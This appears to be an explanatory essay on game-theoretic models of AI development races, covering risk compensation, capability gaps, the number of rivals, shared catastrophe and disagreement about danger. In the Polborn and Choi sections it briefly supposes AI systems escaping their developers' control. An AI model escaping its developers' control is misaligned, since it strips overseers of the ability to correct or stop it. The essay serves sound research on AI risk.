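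In every period, each state either waits or deploys the technology. A state that deploys can use the most capable version it knows how to build or, at level 2, a less capable version that it understands better. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. The more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides who goes first. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any danger.

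The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity as in the 2013 model, and a disaster gives both −1. A state that waits may be able to win safely later, but its rival may win or cause a disaster first. When the game has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues use the one with the least risk, so their results describe rivals who coordinate as well as they can.

In one example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. Each state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period. The better-understood version causes a disaster in 5% of attempts. Stafford and colleagues vary the danger of the most capable version and report what the states do. The last column below gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, which follows from the model's rules.

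| Danger in each use of the most capable version | While one state is ahead | If the laggard catches up | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 17% | Both deploy their most capable version | Both deploy their most capable version | rises from 5% to 18% |
| 17% to just over 20% | The leader deploys the safer version and the laggard waits | Both deploy their most capable version | 9% to 10% |
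| Higher | Both wait | Both deploy the safer version | 4% |

Suppose research reduces the danger of each use of the most capable version from 25% to 15%. The overall chance of disaster nevertheless rises from 4% to 16%. This is risk compensation, taking more risk because a technology or its safeguards have become safer.

The laggard is the first to change its behaviour. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits, and that an attempt would end the race with probability f, either by winning or by causing a disaster. If the chance of disaster is δ, it wins with probability f − δ, which improves its payoff by e, and causes a disaster with probability δ, which worsens its payoff by 1 − e. The attempt is worthwhile if e(f − δ) is greater than δ(1 − e), which simplifies to

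ef > δ.

With e = 0.3 and f = 0.5, the laggard gambles when δ is below 17%. This is slightly higher than the approximate threshold of 15% because a laggard that waits may still suffer a disaster. Once the laggard is willing to deploy, the leader can't safely wait. If the leader deploys its most capable version, it goes first and, at a danger of 15%, wins immediately four times in five.

After that, the states have no riskier option, so any further improvement in safety reduces the total risk. Reducing the danger from 15% to 5% lowers the overall chance of disaster from 16% to 5%. That is still slightly higher than the 4% at the start of the example, when the technology was too dangerous to use.

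More hostile rivals will deploy the most capable technology at higher levels of danger, so their behavior has less room to get riskier as safety improves. At an enmity of 0.6, the overall chance of disaster is about 8% when the technology is so dangerous that both states avoid its most capable version. Once the danger falls below about 30%, the laggard deploys that version, and the overall chance peaks at about 33%. It drops below its starting level once the danger is below about 7.5%. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk between bitter rivals, who are already using their most dangerous technology, than between milder ones. They suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety gains until they have larger ones to share, or make the less capable version safer so that states will choose it.

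Risk compensation can happen without rivalry, though rivalry makes it worse. The classic example is a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The EA Forum post *Notes on risk compensation* models a single AI laboratory. Others do an amount S of safety work, and the laboratory then chooses the capability, C, of the AI it deploys. Everyone survives with probability e^(−C/S), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. If everyone survives, the laboratory gets C + k, where k is how much better it finds a world without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no AI if S is less than k.

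With k = 1, the laboratory deploys nothing at S = 1, so there is no risk. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the chance rises to 53%. Aeroplanes may have followed this pattern at first. If they were still as unreliable as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes.

Flying got safer in the end because airlines gain very little by flying more recklessly. Safety work also lowers the risk in the example if the laboratory can't reach a capability above 3. Doubling that work from S = 4 to S = 8 then reduces the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 31%, and at S = 30 the chance is about 10%. Risk compensation is therefore strongest when developers hold back out of fear and have a lot to gain by going further. Developers who are already doing everything their chips and budgets allow can't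 respond to safer methods by taking much more risk.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* makes the same point about a related model by Trager and four co-authors. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but once firms reach the limit of the performance they can afford, more safety always reduces the risk. The announcement calls a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a breakthrough that helps at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The reversals in Stafford and colleagues' example are large partly because states have only a few versions to choose from, so a small improvement can make them switch to a much more dangerous one. It seems safer to expect competition to reduce the benefits of safety research than to expect the research to do harm.

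### Is a close race more dangerous than an uneven one?

In most of the models, a large capability gap makes the race safer. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states cut safety sharply when they learn they are close in capability, and compete less when they learn they are far apart.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a more complicated answer, and the laggard's test, ef > δ, explains most of it. A laggard waits if its technology is poor, which makes f low, or if its enmity is moderate. It gambles if it is capable enough to have a chance and hates losing. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with technology it understood better.

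One of Stafford and colleagues' settings shows how large the difference can be. A laggard's attempt ends the race 14% of the time, and 11 of those 14 percentage points are disasters. The better-understood version available to a state at level 2 causes a disaster in only 1% of attempts. Knowledge grows slowly, with a 1% chance of progress in each period. The rules of the model then imply these overall chances of disaster:

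| Enmity | What the laggard does | One state ahead | States level at knowledge level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard takes a gamble that is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, because it finds losing nearly as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.6, the close race is only slightly more dangerous than the uneven one. The difference can be larger when states learn quickly. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.3 and a very dangerous technology, the overall chance of disaster is 4% when one state is ahead and 9% when they are level. The leader in that example can wait because it has a good chance of mastering the technology before its rival catches up.

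Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when they change the model so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, or there are three states instead of two.

A laggard is especially dangerous in this model because it knows less. Its most capable technology performs no better than the leader's safer version but is much more likely to cause a disaster. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a weak team and a strong team that take the same precautions are equally safe. Which assumption fits AI better depends on whether the knowledge that makes a system capable also helps make it safe. If a follower can copy a leader's capabilities without learning how the leader controls them, the pessimistic assumption that laggards are more dangerous looks more realistic.

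Roussel and colleagues also let the gap vary in their race-or-pause model. As in the 2013 model, a state that races is equally dangerous whether it is ahead or behind. For a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty, where C is again how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is, their formulas give these equilibria:

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Only the laggard races | Trust decides | Both pause |
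|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |
| 95% | never | below 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |

A gap can help or hurt a moratorium, depending on how much the states fear a catastrophe. At C = 5, equal states will pause only if they trust each other. With any of the three gaps in the table, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too, so they don't need to trust each other. At C = 2, equal states could sustain a mutual pause, but with a modest gap the laggard would race even if the leader paused, so both race. With a wider gap, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

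A laggard that races alone is less dangerous here than two states racing together, because it usually loses. If the leader would win 88% of the time on equal terms, a laggard that races while the leader pauses wins about 38% of the time. If there is a 15% chance of catastrophe whenever a racing state wins, the overall risk is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

Both studies therefore predict that a laggard may take risks when the leader doesn't, but they differ on how much that matters. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, which gives that prediction some support. A leader's restraint may also be temporary, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader may pause only until safety or its rival catches up.

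Stafford and colleagues note that when a frustrated laggard is about to gamble, other countries might make the world safer either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But helping a laggard that is too weak to gamble could make it just capable enough to try. Other countries would therefore need to know how far behind the laggard was, how much it hated losing and how dangerous its technology was. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model lower enmity never increases the risk.

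In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology in return for access to the leader's other discoveries. The deal needs no outside enforcement if both sides do better by keeping it. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the leader has a reason to offer such a deal only if the two are not too close in capability.

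## Do more rivals make safety harder to sustain?

Most of the models so far have two developers, and economists disagree about what happens when there are more. In the 2013 model, extra teams usually increase the danger, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk. But Mattias Polborn, a co-author of that second paper, finds in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and what a new rival adds to the race.

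### Splitting a pool of resources

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

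There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes a disaster less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely when it is above.

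A simple illustration, which is not the published model, reproduces this pattern. Each of N firms has resources r and spends a share φ of them on speed. It finishes at a rate of rφ per year, and if it finishes first, its AGI causes a disaster with probability φ. A safe winner gets 1 and the losers get 0, while a disaster costs every firm D. Firms discount the future at a rate ρ. When every firm responds as well as it can to the others, φ satisfies

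(ρ/r)[1 − 2(1 + D)φ] + φ[(N − 1)(1 − φ) − N(1 + D)φ] = 0.

The part multiplied by ρ/r reflects how much firms care about when AGI arrives, and it shrinks as resources grow. The rest reflects the contest to be first. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good (D = 1), the chance of disaster is:

| Firms | Scarce resources (r = ρ) | Ten times as much (r = 10ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
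| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 30.8% |

Splitting one rich firm into ten poor ones doubles the risk, from 14.5% to 29.1%. It also doubles the share of the pool that goes into speed, since φ measures both.

The critical number of firms is three here and 2 + 1/D in general. With two firms, each looks forward to AGI and cuts safety partly out of impatience. Extra resources shorten the wait, so impatience matters less. With five firms, each would rather that nobody ever built AGI, because a one-in-five chance of winning doesn't make up for the danger, so firms hold back a little to delay it. With extra resources, AGI arrives so soon that holding back hardly delays it.

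The five rich firms still race because each expects a payoff of −0.13 from racing, compared with −0.26 if it dropped out and the others carried on as before.

A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the model also implies that adding a government rival that puts safety ahead of speed would make the race safer, because private firms would respond by taking more care.

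Whether rivals respond to restraint in this way may depend on how many there are. In Gan's model, each laboratory that survives keeps a business of its own, and one of them also wins a prize. When one of N laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each laboratory's own business, and speed up if it is worth less. With two laboratories, any prize is enough to make the other slow down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the business, and with five, more than fifteen times.

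### Why extra players can reduce recklessness

Polborn's motivating example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody knew whether a bomb of a given power would do so, but the answer would have been the same whoever built it.

In the model, each player chooses a level x, where a higher x means fewer restrictions on its technology. A catastrophe happens if any player's x exceeds a hidden limit that is the same for everyone, so the probability of catastrophe depends only on the highest x. Otherwise, a player wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of all the players' x^α, where α measures how much a stronger technology helps a player win. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning, where π can differ between players.

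A player that is stricter than the loosest player could relax its restrictions to the loosest player's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. So in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, however differently they feel about the risk.

The most reckless player, the one with the highest π, alone determines which levels of x can be stable. If that player doesn't want to go further, nobody does. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because one player's restraint can't reduce a danger that the others create anyway. When α is high enough, this is the only equilibrium, even if every player values winning far less than it fears a catastrophe. Polborn mostly studies the safest equilibrium, which players would reach if they moved one after another.

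If the most reckless player goes slightly further than the others, the increase in its chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N² with N players. This is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, because a small advantage over each rival is less likely to decide a crowded race. But the catastrophe it might cause is just as bad for that player "no matter how many other players die", as Polborn puts it. Adding players therefore reduces the gain from recklessness without reducing most of the downside.

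A small part of what a player loses in a catastrophe does shrink as rivals are added, because the catastrophe also destroys the player's expected winnings, π/N. If π is at most 1, this effect is too weak to matter, and two players are the worst case.

When the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to x, Polborn's formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium simplifies to

απ(N − 1) / [απ(N − 1) + N(N + π)].

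With α = 1 and π = 0.5, the risk is 9.1% for two players, 8.7% for three, 6.8% for five and 4.1% for ten. A single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

(At higher values of α the formula can be too optimistic, because it checks only that players don't gain from small changes. With α = 3 and π = 0.1, values that Polborn uses, it gives 2.6% for ten players, but each of them would gain by doubling its x. Ruling out large changes as well brings the risk to about 3.4%, which is still only half the 6.7% for two players.)

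### Where the two results part

Much of the disagreement comes down to how likely a developer's own carelessness is to matter. In the 2013 model, a team's safety affects the outcome only if that team wins, so extra rivals usually give it less reason to take care.

In the AGI illustration above, the gain from speed shrinks like (N − 1)/N² as the number of firms, N, grows, as in Polborn's model. But a firm's own safety matters only if it wins, so the weight on safety shrinks like 1/N. The ratio of gain to weight is therefore (N − 1)/N, which rises from 0.5 with two firms towards 1. In Polborn's model, players can cause a catastrophe even if they would have lost the contest, so their own recklessness always has its full weight and the ratio falls as N grows. Polborn's model fits a developer whose internal systems could escape while a rival leads the market, while the 2013 model fits one that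 can do serious damage only by reaching the most powerful AI first.

Polborn's result also needs the players to share the same hidden danger. If ten players all choose the same x, the world is in no more danger than if one player chose it. Suppose instead that each player's technology has its own hidden limit, unrelated to the others'. With the same α and π, the condition for a stable x turns out to be exactly the same, so each player takes the same risk as before. The total risk is very different:

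| Players | Risk each player takes | Total risk, one shared limit | Total risk, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 34.3% |

Each player becomes more careful as others join, but the overall danger still rises. AI developers probably fall somewhere between these cases. They use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's approach to alignment may well be shared by the others. But each has its own staff, security and training runs, which can go wrong separately.

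Gan's results also depend on how the danger changes as laboratories join. If the danger from the whole industry at a given pace stays fixed, each laboratory races harder as the field grows, partly because it bears a smaller share of the danger it adds. If each laboratory brings its own fixed danger, the prize can become a weaker incentive to race as the field grows, because each newcomer reduces a laboratory's expected share of the prize but not the business it would lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's main case, this incentive is strongest with three laboratories. Even so, the total risk rises with each added laboratory, at least up to five.

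In Polborn's model, enmity is π/(1 + π), so the condition that π is at most 1 means that enmity is at most 0.5. Polborn considers this mild, because a player with π = 1 would accept an even gamble between winning and a catastrophe, and almost nobody would take that bet. That seems right for a company that fears only for its market share, but it is less obvious for a state that expects to be at the mercy of whoever wins. At π = 10, an enmity of about 0.91, the formula with α = 1 gives a risk of 29% with two players, rising to a peak of 35% with four.

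Finally, Polborn keeps the most reckless player's attitude fixed as others join, but a real newcomer might be more reckless than anyone already in the race. If a third player with π = 1 joins two players with π = 0.5, the risk in the example rises from 9.1% to 14.3%, because the two original players loosen their restrictions to match. Each new developer could be more reckless than the rest, and that possibility seems a stronger reason to worry about a crowded field than anything in the contest arithmetic.

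### Rushing ahead and waiting for someone else

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with two firms that coordinate to maximise their joint profit. It therefore covers the change from one decision-maker to two, but has no result for adding a third firm.

Each firm has an AI product that is unsafe with probability λ. It can release the product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe product with no competitor earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs the firm L in liability. Releasing a product always reveals whether it is safe, while private testing catches an unsafe product with probability β. A firm that releases an unsafe product withdraws it after one period. If only one firm releases in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the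 other firm enters.

Suppose testing is perfect, so an early release teaches the firms nothing extra. Let λ = 52%, L = 1 and k = 0.6, and give both periods equal weight. An early release then loses 0.04 on average in the first period, and two firms that coordinated would both wait.

A competing firm also considers its head start, which gives it an extra 10% of the market in the second period, but only if both products are safe, because otherwise there is no contest for customers. If the products' risks are unrelated, both are safe 23% of the time, and the head start is worth 0.023. If the products are so alike that both are safe or neither is, both are safe 48% of the time, and the head start is worth 0.048.

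When the products are identical, the gain from a head start outweighs the loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. When the products are unrelated, a firm that releases early alone loses 0.04 and gains 0.023, so it waits if it expects its rival to wait. But if both release early, they split the market and each loses only 0.02, so a firm that expects its rival to release early does the same. This is an assurance game, and Choi and colleagues attribute the bad equilibrium to the fear of missing out.

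Similarity between developers therefore makes a hasty release more tempting, although it also limits the number of separate things that can go wrong, as discussed in the last section.

When testing is imperfect, similarity can also make firms wait longer than is good for them. Suppose two products are identical, λ = 59%, testing catches an unsafe product 80% of the time, and L and k are as before. A firm that releases alone expects a payoff of 0.07, while its rival, which watches and copies only a success, expects 0.16. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects 0.10. Neither firm will therefore release first, even though their combined payoff would be 0.23 if one did and is only 0.20 if both wait.

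Society may benefit from a longer wait than is best for the firms. Choi and colleagues show that when the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, the best outcome for society is for both firms to wait. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any further damage. This assumption fits a faulty medical chatbot much better than a system that escapes its developer's control, because after an escape nobody could learn from the trial and start again.

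### What a new rival brings

These models answer different questions because they keep different things fixed as the number of developers changes.

| Model | What stays fixed | Effect of more rivals on total risk | Real question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The prize and the range of capabilities | Usually rises | Should another able team join a race that only one can win? |
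| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | Rises | Should a regulator break up a large developer, or let two merge? |
| Polborn | The prize, the most reckless player's attitude and a danger common to all | Falls if enmity is at most 0.5 | What if another developer, no more reckless than the rest, uses the same methods? |
| Gan, industry danger fixed | Each laboratory's compute, the prize and the total danger at a given pace | Rises | How much does rivalry alone change behaviour? |
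| Gan, danger per laboratory fixed | Each laboratory's compute, the prize and the danger from each at a given pace | Rises in the cases calculated | What if a newcomer brings its own chips and its own chance of an accident? |
| Choi and colleagues | The size of the market and the chance that each product is unsafe | Can rise or fall (one decision-maker to two) | What if two products under common control began to compete? |

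Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also ask what happens when each firm gets more resources but the number of firms stays the same. This is the relevant comparison for a compute subsidy or a limit on chip sales.

Gan's version with a fixed danger per laboratory seems the most realistic for a company that enters with new money and new data centres, because the newcomer doesn't take its chips from existing developers and can have an accident that they would not have had. A merger is harder to classify. If the merged company keeps all of its chips and staff working on one system, the industry's resources stay the same and fewer firms compete for the prize, so the fixed-pool result applies. If it keeps two teams building two systems, the rivalry between them may end, but both sources of accidents remain.

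## Does fear of a shared disaster make developers hold back?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of a disaster that would ruin every developer does not affect when they deploy. The argument takes only a few lines of algebra and depends on the assumption that one developer's restraint doesn't make anyone safer.

### A danger that cancels out

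In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition for deploying first is

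V > I/[(1 − 2S)π].

D has dropped out. But deploying is worth more than nothing to the leader only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π],

which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Players in it deploy although they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose even more by letting the rival go first.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AGI is worth 10 and costs 1 to deploy, it is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster costs each player 50. The leader then expects −3 and the follower −10, so each player tries to be the leader. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Holding back is worth about 0 to that country instead of −10, so a worse war makes it more reluctant to strike.

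The follower's payoff assumes that the rival is about to deploy. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. But if neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than −3. A player in the suicide region would therefore hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, which makes this an assurance game.

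The size of the disaster matters a good deal once we allow for this. Here are the values of AGI at which deployment is worthwhile, with the other numbers unchanged.

| | Disaster costs each player 50 | Disaster costs each player 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying is better if the rival is about to deploy | V above 1.25 | V above 1.25 |
| Deploying is better if the rival will hold back | V above 13.75 | V above 26.25 |
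| The two players together gain from deployment | V above 26.25 | V above 51.25 |

If the AGI is worth 20, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma when the harm from a disaster, D, is 50 and in an assurance game when it is 100. This assumes that a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy. Tan shows that the suicide region widens as D grows and concludes that greater danger doesn't restrain the race. But the same widening means that mutual restraint is stable over a larger range, although the players still need some reason to trust each other.

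Tan argues that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that might frighten developers into cooperating, wouldn't stop the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. Tan's reason is that a warning shot would raise the players' estimates of D, which isn't in the condition for deploying first. This conclusion follows if each player is sure that the other will deploy. But if the players are in a prisoner's dilemma and could still make an agreement, a warning shot could turn the dilemma into an assurance game, in which the agreement could hold without punishments.

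A warning shot could also convince players that a disaster is more likely, not just that it would be worse. A higher chance of disaster does restrain them somewhat, because it makes them less likely to enjoy the prize. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* illustrates this with a simple game. Building AI costs 1, and a player that builds alone takes 10 from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose 10 instead. When that chance is 50%, each player should do whatever the other does. The payoffs imply that when the chance is below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does. If the rival is building, holding back is better only when the chance is above 90%, so fear alone would not stop a race that has already started unless disaster were that likely.

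### What one developer's restraint can change

Suppose a developer expects its rival to race. Let p₁ be the chance of disaster if only the rival races and p₂ the chance if both do. Let D be what a disaster would cost this developer, beyond losing the prize, and let G be the amount that racing adds to its expected winnings. It should hold back if

(p₂ − p₁)D > G.

The left side is the danger a developer removes by holding back, and the right side is what it gives up. In Tan's model p₂ = p₁, so the left side is zero however large D is. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption and note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

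The two-developer example shows how much this matters. Suppose the prize is 1 and q = 0.8, so a developer that races beats one that holds back four times in five. Suppose also that racing brings a 10% chance of disaster, which could arise in three ways. Both developers' systems might share one flaw, so that a second racer adds no danger. Only the winner's system might be able to cause a disaster. Or each racer might separately have a 10% chance of causing one, whoever wins. The table shows how large a developer's loss from a disaster must be, as a multiple of the prize, before that developer should hold back.

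| Source of the disaster | Risk it adds if the rival holds back | Hold back if D is above | Risk it adds if the rival races | Hold back if D is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw common to both | 10 points | 2.2 | 0 points | never |
| The winner's system only | 8 points | 2.75 | 2 points | 12.5 |
| Each racer's system separately | 10 points | 2.2 | 9 points | 2.5 |

The source of the danger matters much more when the rival races than when it holds back, when it hardly matters. With separate dangers, the outcome depends on trust only if D is between 2.2 and 2.5, and any greater fear makes both developers hold back. With a common flaw, the outcome depends on trust at every D above 2.2.

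*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares an AI race to global Russian roulette, with several powers each accepting a serious risk of losing control. But each extra racer adds less danger than the one before. If each racer independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the tenth adds only about 4 percentage points to the total risk, because the other nine may already have caused one. One developer's restraint therefore improves safety less when its rivals are already reckless.

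Holding back can also reduce the danger from the rival's own system. In another AI Impacts model, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of its safety work also protects its rival. In one case, the rival puts everything into capabilities, so a player that puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player still does best by putting everything into safety, because it prefers a safer victory for the rival to an unsafe victory of its own. This result depends on the rival using the player's safety work, and AI Impacts stresses that such results are sensitive to the numbers chosen.

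A third possibility is that holding back leads the rival to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that holds back may also slow its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that stop can't restart, and only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger. A firm that stops therefore doesn't reduce the danger if its rival carries on. But when the risk is high, a rival that sees the firm stop will want to stop too, and this is why danger restrains firms in the model.

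A developer may believe that its racing makes the world safer. In Tan's model, if a player thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels out. The advantage of deploying first grows by D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the earlier example, with D = 50, a player that thinks its AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 78% would deploy an AGI of any value to stop the rival from deploying first. For such players, a warning shot that raises D speeds up the race. Writing in TIME in 2023, Katja Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice, where one person sprints for the far shore because he thinks he can sprint more carefully than someone else.

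The premium reverses for a player that thinks its rival is safer. If it puts its rival's chance of success at 90% and its own at 80%, it deploys first only if V is above 7.5 when D is 50, and above 13.75 when D is 100. Greater fear of disaster therefore makes a player more patient if it thinks its rival is the safer of the two, and less patient if it thinks its rival is the riskier. D has no effect only when the two look equally safe.

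### When developers disagree about the danger

The analysis so far assumes that both developers agree on how likely a disaster is, but real experts disagree. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 43% of AI experts agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. AI safety researchers disagreed with that statement much more strongly than academics and engineers did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even developers trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

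In the original two-developer example, a developer loses only the prize if there is a disaster. Let d be the chance that a winner who skipped safety causes a disaster. At q = 0.8, a developer whose rival pays for safety also pays if it believes d is at least 0.375. If its rival skips safety, it pays if it believes d is at least 0.6. Suppose the true value of d is 0.5, and each developer knows what the other believes about d but isn't persuaded by it.

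| A believes | B believes | What they do | True chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Both skip | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both pay or both skip | 0% or 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Only B pays | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Both pay | 0% |

In the first row, B is right about the danger and would pay for safety if A did. But A is so optimistic that it would refuse to pay whatever B did, and B isn't worried enough to pay alone, so neither pays.

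In the third row, B pays for safety whatever A does, but this reduces the risk only from 50% to 40% because A doesn't pay and still wins four times in five. In the last row, B's pessimism solves the trust problem. A knows that B will pay, so A pays too. A very worried developer can therefore lead a moderately worried rival to pay for safety, but it usually loses to an optimistic one.

Average beliefs can be misleading for the same reason. The beliefs in the third row average 0.45, and two developers who both believed 0.45 could both pay. With more developers, an unusually optimistic one becomes more likely. If each independently has a 20% chance of underestimating the danger so badly that it skips safety no matter what the others do, the chance that at least one does so is 67% with five developers and 89% with ten. Tan connects the saviour premium with this problem, which Nick Bostrom and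 colleagues named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Polborn's most reckless player could be a developer that wants to win more than the others do, or one that has made a mistake.

Developers can also disagree about how much safety work slows them down. Only 17% of the experts in the survey agreed that it slows progress. A developer that believes d is 0.2 skips safety at q = 0.8, but if it thinks that safety barely slows it down, with q = 0.55, it takes safety measures whatever its rival does. Showing developers that a safety measure would barely slow them down may therefore persuade them to adopt it, even if they can't be persuaded that the danger is great.

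### Perceived danger and the size of the group

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) studies how perceived danger affects the spread of ethical norms among AI researchers. In its model, 100 researchers work in groups of N. Each starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows a norm, at a cost c, or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, everyone in that group loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r. Both r and m are the researchers' perceptions, which may be wrong.

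The researchers learn by imitation rather than by calculating their best choice. A randomly chosen researcher compares payoffs with another and is more likely to copy the other's behaviour if it earned more. Researchers also sometimes change their behaviour at random.

Following the norm makes a difference only if the group would otherwise be exactly one follower short. The payoffs therefore imply that the norm spreads roughly when

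rm × (chance that the group is one follower short) > c.

This is the earlier inequality in another form, with perceived danger on the left and the benefit given up by holding back on the right. Only the product rm matters, so a 10% chance of losing everything motivates researchers as much as a certain loss of 10%.

A single member is less likely to be decisive in a larger group. Suppose a group needs half its members to follow the norm, half of all researchers already do, and rm is 0.5. The left side is then 0.5 for a researcher working alone, about 0.12 in a group of ten and about 0.09 in a group of twenty. A norm that costs 10% of the endowment would therefore spread in groups of ten but not in groups of twenty. If only a tenth of researchers follow the norm, the chance that a group of ten is exactly one follower short is below 1%, so the norm dies out unless chance brings in enough followers.

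LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that norms should be modest and place little burden on those who follow them, and that small groups such as individual laboratories should adopt them voluntarily. The advice about small groups doesn't apply well to a shared disaster. In the model, a group that follows the norm is safe whatever other groups do, but a careful laboratory in the real world can't protect itself from a disaster that starts in a reckless one. The researchers in the model also aren't competing for a prize, so those who ignore the norm avoid its burden but gain no lead.

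They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. In the two-developer example, that is true if both developers believe the exaggeration. If d is really 0.2 and both think it is 0.7, both pay and get 0.50 each instead of 0.40. If only one believes it, that developer pays alone and gets 0.20, and the risk falls only from 20% to 16%. Exaggeration could also backfire with developers that consider themselves safer than their rivals, since they would feel a stronger need to finish first.

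### Whose losses count

A developer can judge the danger correctly and still race because, as in Gan's model, it counts only its own losses. A company with limited liability can't lose more than it owns. If its business is worth as much as the prize (D = 1), it races in all three versions of the 10% example whatever its rival does, even if a disaster would cost the rest of the world a thousand times as much.

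The people who run the company may have different incentives from the company itself. They would suffer in a global disaster too, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. But a commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that they may also hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death, and so see delay as a danger to themselves.

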